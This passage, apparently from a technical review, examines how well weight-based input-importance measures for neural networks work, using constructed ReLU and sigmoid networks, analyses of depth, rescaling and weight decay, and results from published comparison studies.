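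Inactive neurons account for only a small part of the gap. Half the neurons in each layer are inactive. In the network with two hidden layers, this closes three quarters of the paths and reduces the absolute total from 127 to about 32. Cancellation then reduces it to about 1. With five hidden layers, closed paths reduce the total by a factor of 32 and cancellation reduces it by a factor of more than 5,000.

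The absolute totals also rank the inputs poorly. In such a network, they would vary by only about 8 per cent between inputs, because each total averages over so many weights, while the gradients would range from almost zero to 2 or more. The numbers will differ in a trained network, because training gives the weights structure that random ones lack, but they still show that an absolute score can fail badly for a reason that Song and Li do not mention.

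### Why biases and data matter

The path formula has no separate term for the biases, but each bias shifts a neuron's pre-activation and so affects its slope. Any score that uses only weights leaves out this effect.

Two networks can have identical weights but different biases. In the first, the neurons that x₁ feeds are active on every example. In the second, their biases are so negative that they are dead, and x₁ has no effect on the output. Any formula that uses only the weights must give x₁ the same score in both networks. If another input x₂ feeds other neurons that stay active, x₁ can be more important than x₂ in the first network and less important in the second, while their scores stay the same.

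The argument applies to the input-weight sum, Garson's shares, HVS, the signed sum and any similar formula. It would fail in a linear network, because the biases would shift the output without affecting the gradient.

Balduzzi and colleagues analyse a network with one input x and one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, in which every weight from the input is 1. The bias of neuron i subtracts a threshold bᵢ from x, so the neuron is active when x is above bᵢ. The derivative of the output is the sum of the output weights of all neurons whose thresholds lie below x. As x increases, the derivative jumps at each threshold. The signed sum, which adds up all the output weights, is correct only when x is above every threshold.

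Including the biases in the formula would not be enough, because which neurons are active also depends on the data. If all the data lie below most of the thresholds, for example, few neurons are ever active. The same network can therefore depend heavily on an input in one dataset and ignore it in another. In *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) put the path products in one list, "ignoring the non-linearities", and use a separate table of zeros and ones to record which paths are active for a given example. Computing the output requires both the list and the table.

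This argument proves that every weight-only score is wrong for some networks, but it does not show how often training produces such networks. Training adjusts weights and biases together, so they may be related in ways that make the worst cases rare.

### What depth adds

If each neuron is active half the time, independently of the others, half the paths are open in a network with one hidden layer, a quarter with two and 1/32 with five. In the network that Song and Li used, about 200 of the 800 paths from a pixel to an output neuron would be open at any one time.

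Hanin and Nica prove that this model of independent neurons is correct for ReLU networks with random weights and biases distributed symmetrically around zero. Reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights and bias gives an equally likely network in which the neuron's pre-activation has the opposite sign. Each neuron therefore has an even chance of being active at a given input, and Hanin and Nica show that these chances are independent across neurons. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same independent on-off switches in its analysis of gradients.

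The covariance formula of Balduzzi and colleagues implies that, in a random network, the correlation between the signed-sum weight score and the gradient is the square root of the share of paths that are open. Path products in such a network are uncorrelated with one another and equally variable, so the correlation between two sums of them depends only on how much their paths overlap. The signed sum includes every path, while the gradient includes only the open ones.

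| Hidden layers | Share of paths open | Correlation of the signed sum with the gradient at one example | Correlation of the signed sum with the average gradient over 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.71 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

For a single example, the signed sum becomes almost useless as the network gets deeper, which supports Song and Li's prediction. The weights are a better guide in the last column. It assumes, as Balduzzi and colleagues do, that any two examples activate a quarter of each layer's neurons in common, as they would if a coin toss decided each neuron's state. Different examples then open different paths, and over many examples each path is open about equally often. The average gradient therefore comes to resemble the signed sum again, though deeper networks need many more examples.

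This recovery applies to the average of the signed gradient. Averaging the gradient's absolute value would not give the same benefit, because positive and negative values would no longer offset each other.

The gradients also become less alike with depth. Balduzzi and colleagues show that the correlation between the gradients at two examples halves with each layer, falling to about 0.03 after five. A weight score gives each input one number for all examples, so it cannot describe gradients that are so weakly correlated. Connections that skip layers slow the decline, and in the paper's basic model of such a network, the correlation after five layers is 0.24.

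Real neurons do not behave like coin tosses, even before training. Balduzzi and colleagues found that neurons in untrained networks were active for half the inputs on average. With batch normalisation, which re-centres and rescales each layer's signals, most neurons were active for about half the inputs. Without it, the neurons in the fiftieth layer were either always active or always inactive, so the same paths stay open from one example to the next, and averaging over more examples does not bring the closed ones back.

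### When closed paths change the ranking

Inactive neurons can make weight scores misleading in a network of any depth, including one with a single hidden layer. Song and Li's reason for distrusting these scores therefore applies just as much to the shallow networks for which researchers designed the scores.

The error is harder to correct in deeper networks. With one hidden layer, it is enough to know each hidden neuron's average slope. Mak and Blanning's measure uses these slopes and, before scaling, equals the average gradient over the dataset. With two hidden layers, a path is open only when both of its neurons are active at the same time. Suppose that neuron j is active on half the examples and neuron k only on the other half. Each has an average slope of 1/2, and multiplying the two implies that the path is open a quarter of the time, but it is never open. A correct average requires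 data on pairs of neurons, and each further layer adds another neuron to each combination.

Closing paths need not change the ranking. If 31 of every 32 paths are closed and the open ones hold 1/32 of each input's signed sum, every gradient is 1/32 of the corresponding score and the order of the inputs stays the same. But in a network with one hidden layer, a single inactive neuron can reverse the order of x₁ and x₂ if it carries most of the signed sum of x₁ and hardly any of that of x₂. When the signed sum ranks inputs wrongly, it is because different inputs lose different fractions of their totals.

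The structure of a fully connected network limits where such differences can come from. Every path from an input enters a neuron in the first hidden layer, and from there onwards the paths are the same for all inputs. The gradient is therefore

∂y/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × gⱼBⱼ

where Bⱼ is the effect of neuron j's output on the final output through all the later layers. The factor gⱼBⱼ does not depend on the input. If the first-layer weights of two inputs are proportional to each other, closed paths take the same fraction from both, however many layers follow. Inputs lose different fractions only if they rely on different neurons in the first hidden layer.

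Song and Li's conclusion about deeper networks therefore also depends on the premise that trained networks close paths unevenly across inputs, and that this unevenness grows as layers are added. The calculation for random networks makes this plausible for single examples but less so for averages over many examples. Experiments are needed to test whether it is true of trained networks.

### Rescaling neurons

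Some weight scores have another weakness that has nothing to do with inactivity. Doubling a ReLU's pre-activation doubles its output, and the same is true of any positive factor λ:

ReLU(λz) = λ ReLU(z)

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. In the thread that rboire started, Wendy Czika, another SAS employee, warned more generally that completely different sets of weights can produce the same model.

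The input-weight sum changes under this operation because it includes the incoming weights but not the outgoing ones. If λ is large enough for one neuron, that neuron dominates the sum, and its incoming weights determine the ranking. In the network with neurons A and B, rescaling B by a factor of 10 changes the scores of x₁ and x₂ from 0.9 and 0.5 to 1.8 and 3.2, so x₂ now ranks first.

Rescaling also changes HVS scores. Each incoming connection keeps its share of the neuron's total incoming weight, because λ multiplies all the incoming weights, but the neuron's smaller outgoing weights reduce its share at the neurons it feeds. The same rescaling of B raises the HVS score of x₁ from 0.47 to 0.73, which happens to correct the ranking.

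Path products do not change, because any path through the neuron contains one incoming and one outgoing weight, so λ cancels. Gonon and colleagues (2024) note that rescaling also does not change which paths are active, since a positive factor cannot change the sign of a pre-activation.

| Measure | After rescaling a hidden ReLU neuron |
|---|---|
| Input-weight sum | Changes |
| Garson's shares, output weight cancels | Same |
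| Garson's shares, output weight kept | Changes |
| HVS | Changes |
| Sum of absolute path products | Same |
| Signed connection-weight sum | Same |
| Input gradient | Same |

HVS is closely related to the absolute path products. If one rescales every hidden neuron, layer by layer, so that its absolute incoming weights add up to 1, the shares equal those weights. In a network with one output, HVS then gives the absolute path sums divided by a constant. The HVS score of an unscaled ReLU network therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice among equivalent sets of weights.

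How much this matters in practice depends on the weights that training produces. Gonon and colleagues tested it on pruning, the removal of weights that seem unimportant. They trained ResNet-18 and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of its weights, chosen either by absolute size or by the absolute products along the paths through each weight. After retraining, both methods gave the same accuracy. But when they randomly rescaled the neurons before pruning, the size method removed different weights and accuracy dropped sharply, while the path method removed the same weights as before. Ordinary training had evidently left the weights on a reasonable scale. The experiment did not test the ranking of inputs, but it suggests that rescaling is a bigger danger when someone has altered a network after training.

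Sigmoid networks do not allow this kind of rescaling, because doubling a sigmoid's pre-activation does not double its output. Smooth functions such as the GELU do not allow it either, but the leaky ReLU does, as the ReLU does.

### Scaling the inputs

Changing the units of an input affects every score. Converting a distance from metres to kilometres divides its values by 1,000, so its outgoing weights must be 1,000 times larger for the network to give the same predictions. This raises the input's score on all the weight measures. The gradient also increases, because a change of one kilometre has a larger effect than a change of one metre.

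The usual remedy is to put all the inputs on a similar scale before training, and Song and Li assume that users have done so. When inputs have not been scaled, they recommend multiplying a score based on the absolute derivative by the input's standard deviation, which gives the effect of a typical change in that input.

Niño-Adan, Portillo and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Influence on ANN-Based Models Performance*, recommend an adjustment in the opposite direction. When a network receives inputs already divided by their standard deviation or range, they divide each input's weight score by the same quantity. This converts the score back to the effect of one unit of the unscaled input, apart from a decimal-point shift they apply to make the variables comparable. They call the result the input's actual contribution.

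The effect per unit is useful for predicting what a specific change in an input would do, but the effect of a typical change is usually more relevant for choosing the variables that matter in a dataset. For example, an input that only varies between 0.50 and 0.51 may have a large effect per unit, yet account for very little of the variation in the predictions because it changes so little.

Niño-Adan and colleagues tested their proposal on networks with three hidden neurons and no nonlinear activation function. Every slope in these networks is 1, so the experiments isolate the effect of input scaling but don't test how weight scores behave when neurons are inactive.

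## Small networks in which the weights give the wrong ranking

The path formula implies that closed paths can reverse the ranking of two inputs, and two to four hidden neurons are enough for this to happen. In the three networks below, both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and no weight is negative, so positive and negative paths cannot cancel, and the signed connection-weight sum equals the sum of absolute path products. The input-weight sum, the path products and HVS also rank the inputs in the same order in each network. When that order is wrong, the cause is therefore inactive neurons, not a lost sign or a normalisation step.

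### A dead neuron

Take one hidden layer with two ReLU neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(4x₁ − 5)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂)

y = 3h₁ + h₂

Each input has a single outgoing weight, so the input-weight sums are 4 and 1. The path products are 4 × 3 = 12 and 1 × 1 = 1. HVS gives 0.75 and 0.25, because h₁ has three quarters of the output weight and x₁ is its only input. Every score ranks x₁ well above the other input.

The term 4x₁ is never more than 4, so the pre-activation of h₁ is never above −1. The neuron therefore outputs zero for every input in the range, so the network computes y = x₂ and changing x₁ does not affect the output.

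Changing the bias of h₁ from −5 to 0 makes the network y = 12x₁ + x₂. The weights don't change, so the scores don't either, but the path products now equal the true effects.

Biases between these two values show how much of the range of x₁ can leave h₁ inactive before the weights give the wrong ranking. If the bias is −b, with b between 0 and 4, h₁ becomes active once x₁ exceeds b/4, and moving x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 3(4 − b) to y. This exceeds the effect of x₂ until b reaches about 3.67. So x₁, whose path product is 12 times larger than that of x₂, has the larger effect unless h₁ is inactive over more than eleven twelfths of the range. If its path product were only 1.5 times larger, x₁ would have the smaller effect once h₁ was inactive over more than a third of the range.

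### A blocked route beyond an active neuron

The next network has two hidden layers:

a₁ = ReLU(2x₁), a₂ = ReLU(x₂)

b₁ = ReLU(3a₁ − 7), b₂ = ReLU(0.2a₁ + a₂)

y = 5b₁ + b₂

The input-weight sums are 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Two paths leave x₁, with products 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 and 2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, so its total is 30.4, against 1 for x₂. For HVS, the backward rule that Ben-Hdech and colleagues set out gives b₁ a contribution of 5/6 and b₂ a contribution of 1/6. All of b₁'s contribution and a sixth of b₂'s pass to a₁. The HVS scores are 0.86 for x₁ and 0.14 for x₂.

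The pre-activation of b₁ is 6x₁ − 7, which is again at most −1, so b₁ is dead. The first input then affects the output only through the weak connection to b₂. The network computes y = 0.4x₁ + x₂, so the second input matters two and a half times as much as the first.

Here a₁ is active for every positive x₁, so an analyst who looked for dead neurons in the first hidden layer would find none. But the largest weight leaving a₁ leads to an inactive neuron. Song and Li's warning about the outgoing weights of an inactive neuron covers the weight of 5 leaving b₁. The weight of 3 leaving a₁ is just as misleading, although a₁ is active.

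This failure can occur only with at least two hidden layers, which gives some support to the claim that depth makes the problem worse. Mak and Blanning's remedy for one hidden layer multiplies each path by the average slope of its hidden neuron. Applying it only to the first layer would not help here, because both neurons in that layer have a slope of 1 and the score of x₁ would stay at 30.4.

Deleting b₁ before computing the scores changes the path products to 0.4 and 1, which are exactly right, and the HVS scores to 0.17 and 0.83, which are in the right order. The same step also works for the network with h₁. However, finding the dead neurons requires running data through the network, so the scores no longer come from the weights alone. Deletion also doesn't deal with neurons that are inactive on only some of the examples.

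With a bias of −3 instead of −7, b₁ is active only when x₁ exceeds 0.5. The gradient for x₁ is 0.4 below that point and 30.4 above it, which averages 15.4 over the whole range. The scores now rank the inputs correctly, though the path product overstates the effect of x₁ by about a factor of two. On a dataset where x₁ is always below 0.5, the network would again behave as 0.4x₁ + x₂, and the ranking would be wrong.

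### A saturated sigmoid

In the last network, s is the logistic sigmoid:

y = 5s(10x₁ + 10) + s(x₂ − 0.5)

For x₁ and x₂ respectively, the input-weight sums are 10 and 1, the path products are 50 and 1, and the HVS values are 0.83 and 0.17. As x₁ moves from 0 to 1, the pre-activation of its neuron moves from 10 to 20, where the sigmoid is almost flat, so the output y changes by about 0.0002. Moving x₂ over the same range raises the other neuron's output from 0.378 to 0.622 and changes y by about 0.245, roughly a thousand times as much.

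The saturated neuron still adds about 5 to every prediction, and y always lies between 5.37 and 5.63. Deleting the neuron would ruin the predictions, so the repair here is to replace it with a constant.

Changing the bias from 10 to −5 centres the neuron on the steep part of the curve. Moving x₁ from 0 to 1 then changes y by 4.93, and the input with the highest score is now the most important one, although the scores have not changed.

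| Network | Input-weight sums (x₁, x₂) | Path products (x₁, x₂) | HVS (x₁, x₂) | Change in y when the input rises from 0 to 1 (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead neuron, bias −5 | 4, 1 | 12, 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0, 1 |
| Same weights, bias 0 | 4, 1 | 12, 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 12, 1 |
| Blocked route, bias −7 | 2, 1 | 30.4, 1 | 0.86, 0.14 | 0.4, 1 |
| Same weights, bias −3 | 2, 1 | 30.4, 1 | 0.86, 0.14 | 15.4, 1 |
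| Saturated sigmoid, bias 10 | 10, 1 | 50, 1 | 0.83, 0.17 | 0.0002, 0.245 |
| Same weights, bias −5 | 10, 1 | 50, 1 | 0.83, 0.17 | 4.93, 0.245 |

The average gradient over the range gives the right order in all six rows, but gradients measured at only a few examples can give the wrong order if a neuron switches on very steeply.

### What constructed networks can and cannot show

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that larger weights always mean more influence. But these networks are extreme by design: each input has its own first-layer neuron, so one dead neuron can block x₁'s entire effect on the output. In a fully connected layer of 40 neurons with weights of similar size, one dead neuron would remove only about a fortieth of any input's total. Hand-picked examples don't show how often training leaves inactive mainly the neurons that carry one input's influence.

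Some working networks have weights that were not set by training. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had language models write the weights of small networks directly from plain-language specifications. Ten of these networks select a route for a network address based on the longest prefix, or opening string of bits, that the address matches. In six of the ten, the output weight for a prefix is 2 raised to the power of its length, so a longer match outweighs all the shorter ones.

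An 8-bit prefix then has a weight of 256 and matches one in 256 possible addresses, while a 16-bit prefix has a weight of 65,536 and matches one in 65,536. The larger a neuron's outgoing weight, the more rarely the neuron is active. Suppose that a table contains one route of each length and that all the incoming weights have size 1. The absolute path products total 65,792 for the first bit of the address and 65,536 for the sixteenth. These scores rank the two bits correctly but are almost equal, even though flipping the first bit can change the route for 256 times as many addresses.

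This pattern comes from the writers' solution to a particular problem, and training may not produce anything like it. But the solution gives the correct answer for every address, so large weights on rarely active neurons can be part of a sensible design.

### Whether training shrinks useless weights

A defender of weight scores can reply with the long-standing argument that training would never leave weights of 4 and 3 on a neuron that does nothing. According to Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa, all methods that analyse a trained network are based on the principle that training should discover the important inputs and the final network should reflect them.

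Training on the data does not change the weights of a dead ReLU neuron such as h₁. Training changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. For the incoming weight of h₁, this derivative contains the neuron's slope, which is zero. For the outgoing weight, it contains the neuron's output, which is also zero. The weights of 4 and 3 and the bias of −5 would therefore stay the same even if the target depended strongly on x₁, so a zero gradient does not show that the input is useless. Bhattacharjee and colleagues include these zero derivatives in a proof about what networks cannot learn from examples.

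A neuron could end up like this if it was active early in training, acquired large weights, and then became inactive after one big update. According to *Synaptic Stripping* (2023), optimisers that adapt their step sizes can make such updates, and the resulting dead neurons tend to appear early and persist. *Aurora* (2026) also reports dead neurons in the early layers of a large language model.

A network can keep useless weights even if none of its neurons are inactive. If an input is zero in every training example, like a corner pixel that is blank in every image, its outgoing weights get no gradient from the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a network that learns the day of the week from dates between 1900 and 2099. The inputs that encode other centuries are always zero in training, so without weight decay their weights keep their random starting values, and a score based on those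 weights would reflect the initialisation.

The neuron b₁ is more likely than h₁ to become active again, because the weight from x₁ to a₁ still receives a gradient through b₂. If training raises this weight from 2 to more than 2.33, the pre-activation of b₁ becomes positive when x₁ is near 1. This fits the rule in *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU* (2020) that a dead neuron can recover only if the distribution of its inputs changes. The inputs to h₁ are the data, which do not change.

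The saturated sigmoid is a mixed case. Its slope is not quite zero, but the derivative of y with respect to the incoming weight of 10 is always below 0.00001, so training hardly changes that weight. The outgoing weight of 5 gets a full gradient because the neuron's output is close to 1. Training adjusts it as though it were a bias, and keeping it large reduces the error if the target values are around 5.5.

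### How fast weight decay works

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, even when the data provide no gradient, as with dead neurons. In the simplest version, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. If the bias shrinks by the same factor, a dead neuron's pre-activation keeps its sign, so the neuron stays dead while its weights shrink. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* that in continuous training, the product of a dead neuron's outgoing weight and the length of its incoming weight vector falls as e^(−2λt).

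Practitioners often exempt biases from decay. In that case h₁ remains dead, but a neuron with negative weights and a positive bias can become active again as its weights shrink.

Decay can take a long time to correct the ranking. The path product of x₁ has to fall from 12 to below 1, so the weights on that path must shrink to about 29 per cent of their original size. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 0.01, this takes about 124,000 steps. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a network to check Sudoku grids for 30,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003. With those settings and a decay strength of 0.01, the path product would have fallen only from 12 to 10.

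Given unlimited time, training with weight decay reduces a dead neuron's weights to zero. At full convergence, the gradient from the data exactly balances the decay on each weight, so a weight that gets no gradient from the data must be zero. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) relates weights to gradients under the same conditions, for any weight matrix in a network.

Some optimisers can make the process much faster. Adam, which is widely used, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. If the decay is applied as a penalty in the loss (L2 regularisation), a weight with no other gradient therefore shrinks by about the learning rate at each step, however small the penalty. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 4 would approach zero in about 4,000 steps. AdamW, a variant that applies the decay separately, does not have this effect.

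Yaguchi, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Adam Induces Implicit Weight Sparsity in Rectifier Neural Networks*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They counted the neurons whose incoming weights had practically vanished:

| Training set-up | Neurons with vanished incoming weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, Adam, L2 penalty | 70% | 98.43% |
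| ReLU, Adam, no penalty | 0% | 98.45% |
| ReLU, momentum gradient descent, L2 penalty | 0% | 98.35% |
| Sigmoid, Adam, L2 penalty | 0% | 98.42% |

Yaguchi and colleagues attribute the 70 per cent to neurons that are active on so few examples that the penalty outweighs the data. In that set-up, training removes such neurons from any weight score. The zeros are harder to interpret because a weight vector's length had to be below 10⁻¹⁵ to count, so the weights of inactive neurons may have shrunk considerably under momentum gradient descent without reaching the threshold. Accuracy was nearly the same throughout, so an analyst can't use it to tell which situation a network is in.

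### Whether trained weights come to match gradients

A stronger version of the reply is that training aligns the first-layer weights with the gradients. According to the Neural Feature Ansatz, a conjecture of this kind, a matrix computed from the first-layer weights is proportional, after training, to some power of a matrix computed from the gradients. Each diagonal entry of the first matrix is the sum of one input's squared outgoing weights, which is closely related to the input-weight sum. Each diagonal entry of the second is the average squared gradient for that input.

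Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove this for linear networks of any depth. With weight decay, the mismatch shrinks exponentially during training from any starting point. But linear networks have no inactive neurons, so the proof does not cover the disputed case.

For ReLU networks, Tansley and colleagues give the counterexample ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with both inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The weight table has zeros off the diagonal because each neuron receives only one input. The gradient table has nonzero entries there because both neurons are active together on a quarter of the examples, and no power of it matches the weight table. Both tables still rank x₁ and x₂ equally. In the network with the dead neuron h₁, the weight table has 16 and 1 on the diagonal and the gradient table has 0 and 1, so the two tables rank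 the inputs in opposite orders.

Other researchers had recommended training with weight decay before ranking inputs. Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa tested this advice by comparing sixteen ranking methods with and without weight decay on seven classification problems. For each method, they removed the lowest-ranked inputs one by one and chose the subset with the best accuracy, preferring the smaller subset in a tie. Weight decay did not clearly improve the results overall. One measure based directly on the size of the weights did better with decay on two problems and worse on four. Another, which uses weights from the whole network, did better on one and worse on five.

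Their table of results also gives some support to the reply. Without weight decay, that first weight measure and a measure based on derivatives never selected subsets with the same size and accuracy. With weight decay, they did so on six of the seven problems. Networks of that period normally used sigmoid or tanh neurons, so we can infer little about dead ReLUs from the experiment, but decay seems to have made the two measures agree more often. On balance, though, the weight measure selected worse inputs with decay than without it.

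## Tests of weight measures in networks with one hidden layer

In an earlier comparison of the same sixteen methods, Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa trained networks without weight decay. Two measures that use the plain size of the weights ranked second and third, ahead of all five that use derivatives. This result counts against the view that weights are a poor guide to importance. Other studies of small networks reached conflicting conclusions, partly because researchers judged success in different ways. Some simulated data in which they knew which inputs mattered, while others used real data and checked only whether a network with the selected inputs predicted well.

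### Judging a measure by the accuracy of the selected inputs

Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa took their seven classification problems, including diagnosing heart disease and approving credit applications, from a public repository. They rescaled every input to between 0 and 1 and added one useless input with random values to each problem. Because a network's final weights depend on its random starting weights, they trained ten networks per problem and averaged each input's scores over the ten. They then trained at least ten more networks on each subset of inputs they compared.

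The two successful weight measures score an input by the size of the weights leaving it, much like the input-weight sum. The only method that performed better holds an input at a constant value and measures how much the network's performance drops. The table compares that method with the better of the two weight measures and with the best of the derivative measures, which tied for fifth place. The number of inputs kept is in brackets.

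| Problem | Weight size | Derivatives | Fixing the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bands | 69.4% (4) | 67.2% (6) | 73.1% (4) |
| Liver disorders | 69.5% (5) | 67.4% (4) | 69.5% (5) |
| Credit approval | 89.3% (9) | 88.2% (5) | 88.3% (6) |
| Heart disease | 81.3% (10) | 82.9% (5) | 76% (5) |
| Diabetes | 77.0% (3) | 77.0% (5) | 77.3% (3) |
| Voting records | 95.9% (12) | 95.4% (6) | 96% (5) |
| Breast cancer | 99.1% (9) | 98.9% (10) | 98.9% (11) |

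The weight measure and the derivative measure are never much more than two percentage points apart, so the ranking depends on small differences. The details of the formula mattered more than the general type of method. Of the three methods that fix an input's value, one came first, one tied for fifth and one came last. One method that uses weights from the whole network tied for fifth, and another came fourteenth.

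The random input could have provided a more direct test, since it was the only input certain to be irrelevant. However, the comparison gives only accuracies and subset sizes, not the random input's position in each ranking.

Accuracy is an easy standard for a measure to meet, as Ben-Hdech and colleagues showed when they tested HVS on eight classification datasets, with 20 runs on each. On every dataset, networks with only the inputs that HVS selected were more accurate on average than networks with all the inputs. The largest gain was on the hepatitis data, where accuracy rose from 70.63 to 77.65 per cent with fewer than 4 of the 19 inputs. On the other seven datasets, the gain was at most 2.4 points and always smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

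Ben-Hdech and colleagues also tried a method that ranks inputs by statistics of the data and ignores the network's weights. It did about as well as HVS, with accuracy within 1.4 points on every dataset.

Accuracy is also a poor test of whether a measure has found all the relevant inputs. One of the eight datasets, waveform, has 21 inputs, which are successive points on a noisy curve. HVS kept fewer than five of them on average, and accuracy was 85.91 per cent, compared with 85.30 per cent for the full set. Because the points carry overlapping information, HVS can leave out most of them, including relevant ones, without lowering the network's accuracy.

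### Weight decay makes the measures agree

Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa concluded that people should not use weight decay when selecting inputs. It tended to harm the best methods and help the worst. For the seven highest-ranked methods, decay improved the result in 13 of 49 comparisons and worsened it in 27. For the other nine, it improved the result in 30 of 61 and worsened it in 16.

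Chance may explain part of this pattern. A method that comes near the top partly through luck will probably do worse in a second trial, and an unlucky method will probably do better, whatever changes between the trials.

But decay also made the methods agree, which chance does not explain. With decay, seven of the sixteen measures kept the same number of inputs and gave the same accuracy on every problem except liver disorders. Three of these seven use weights and four use derivatives. Without decay, the same seven measures kept from 5 to 21 inputs on the bands problem.

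The path formula suggests a reason. Weight decay keeps weights small, so the pre-activations of sigmoid neurons tend to stay near zero, where the slopes are nearly equal. The derivatives then add little information to what the weights already provide. Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa did not measure the slopes, so this is a conjecture, but *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) also links regularisation to a closer match between the size of a neuron's weights and its importance.

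Agreement did not lead to better choices of inputs. On the bands problem, one of the two successful weight measures reached 70.6 per cent with 5 inputs before decay, but 68.6 per cent with 12 inputs afterwards.

### Simulated data with known answers

With simulated data, researchers know which inputs matter and can check a measure's ranking against that. In a 1999 review, Leray and Gallinari tested HVS and other methods on synthetic problems, using networks with one hidden layer of 10 neurons. One problem was a harder version of waveform, with 19 inputs of pure noise added to the original 21. HVS discarded all 19 noise inputs and kept 16 of the original ones. Accuracy rose from 82.51 per cent with no selection to 85.16 per cent.

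This is better evidence for HVS than a gain in accuracy alone, because a measure unrelated to importance would almost never remove exactly the noise variables. But on other problems HVS kept too many variables. The cause may be the rule for deciding when to stop removing inputs, since even a perfect ranking does not specify how many to keep.

Nath and colleagues (1997), in *Determining the Saliency of Input Variables in Neural-Network Classifiers*, also used simulations. They compared a weight measure with stepwise selection in linear discriminant analysis, an older statistical method that separates classes with a weighted sum of the inputs. The weight measure identified the significant variables "quite well" across a variety of network designs and types of data. They then illustrated it with data on companies that had been acquired or liquidated, a problem similar to the merger predictions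 for which Sen and colleagues used the input-weight sum.

The best-known simulation study was a reply to a comparison on real data. In *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (2003), Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek applied seven methods to a network that predicted the density of brown trout nests from habitat features. They preferred partial derivatives because these gave the most complete results. Their weight method, a form of Garson's, ranked the inputs well but lacked stability.

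Olden and colleagues objected that nobody knows the true importance of the variables in the trout data, so the comparison could not establish which method was most accurate. They generated data from relationships that they had defined themselves and measured how closely each method's ranking matched the true one:

| Method | Average similarity to the true ranking |
|---|---|
| Signed connection-weight sum | 0.92 |
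| The other methods | 0.28 to 0.74 |

The signed sum was the only method that consistently ranked all the inputs correctly. The other methods identified only the first few important inputs or none. Garson's measure did worst, although ecologists used it more than any other.

These figures are strong evidence that connection weights can show how important inputs are, because the results were compared with the true relationships in the simulated data. To reach 0.92, the networks had to learn those relationships and the signed sum had to recover them from the weights. The signed sum also beat methods that vary the inputs and observe the output, even though those methods automatically take the activation functions into account.

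By 2018 the received view was that the signed sum works better than Garson's measure, and *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* repeats it. Garson's measure is still used, however. In 2025, *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols* applied it to a small network that estimates the concentrations of two chemicals from two electrical currents. For each chemical, the measure gave more importance to that chemical's own current, as expected, but a test with only two inputs is easy. *Modeling the relationship between residents’ happiness and human settlement quality* used a version of the measure in 2026.

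### Why later simulations disagreed

Later studies challenged the signed sum's lead. Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, simulated data with linear, nonlinear and correlated relationships. Their method replaces one input at a time with random values and measures how much the trained network's predictions worsen. It recovered the true order of importance on every dataset and matched or outperformed the signed sum. Because it needs only the network's predictions, it makes no assumptions about the number of layers or the type of neuron.

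Montaño and Palmer (2003), in *Numeric sensitivity analysis applied to feedforward neural networks*, recommended a measure that uses the slope of the output with respect to each input. They reported that it generally described the inputs' effects best, for both categorical and quantitative inputs.

Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, reversed the earlier ranking of the two main weight measures, finding Garson's measure preferable to the signed sum in every sample he simulated. He argued that most earlier comparisons shared methodological shortcomings, which his simulation was intended to avoid.

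Both results can be right if the simulated relationships had different shapes. The signed sum suits an input that pushes the output in one direction throughout its range, but it can cancel to zero when the effect changes direction, as it did for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In the following network, s is the sigmoid and both inputs lie between 0 and 1:

y = s(10x₁ − 8) + s(−10x₁ + 2) + s(x₂)

As x₁ rises from 0 to 0.5, y falls by 0.79, then returns to its starting value as x₁ rises to 1. x₂ can change y by only 0.23. But the path products of x₁ are 10 and −10, so its signed sum is zero, while the signed sum for x₂ is 1. Garson's measure gives x₁ two thirds of the importance and x₂ one third, which ranks them correctly.

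Garson's measure would therefore do better than the signed sum on data with many such U-shaped relationships, and worse on data where every input has a roughly straight-line effect. Researchers who simulate data know which inputs matter, but the relationships they choose can determine which measure performs better.

Results may also depend on the version of Garson's formula. *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, by Kingston, Maier and Lambert, gives the version in which the output weight cancels. A poor result for this version is only weak evidence that versions that keep the output weight also perform poorly.

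### Large weights on irrelevant inputs

Kingston and colleagues also provide a case in which the signed sum succeeded and failed on the same data. They simulated a time series in which each value depends on three earlier ones:

xₜ = 0.3xₜ₋₁ − 0.6xₜ₋₄ − 0.5xₜ₋₉ + noise

They then trained a network to predict the next value from the previous 15, of which 12 were irrelevant. The network started with five hidden neurons. To decide what to remove, they shuffled the target values, which destroys any real relationship with the inputs, and retrained the network many times. They kept an input only if its signed sum was larger than 95 per cent of its sums with shuffled targets. After several rounds of removal and retraining, only the three relevant inputs and no hidden neurons remained.

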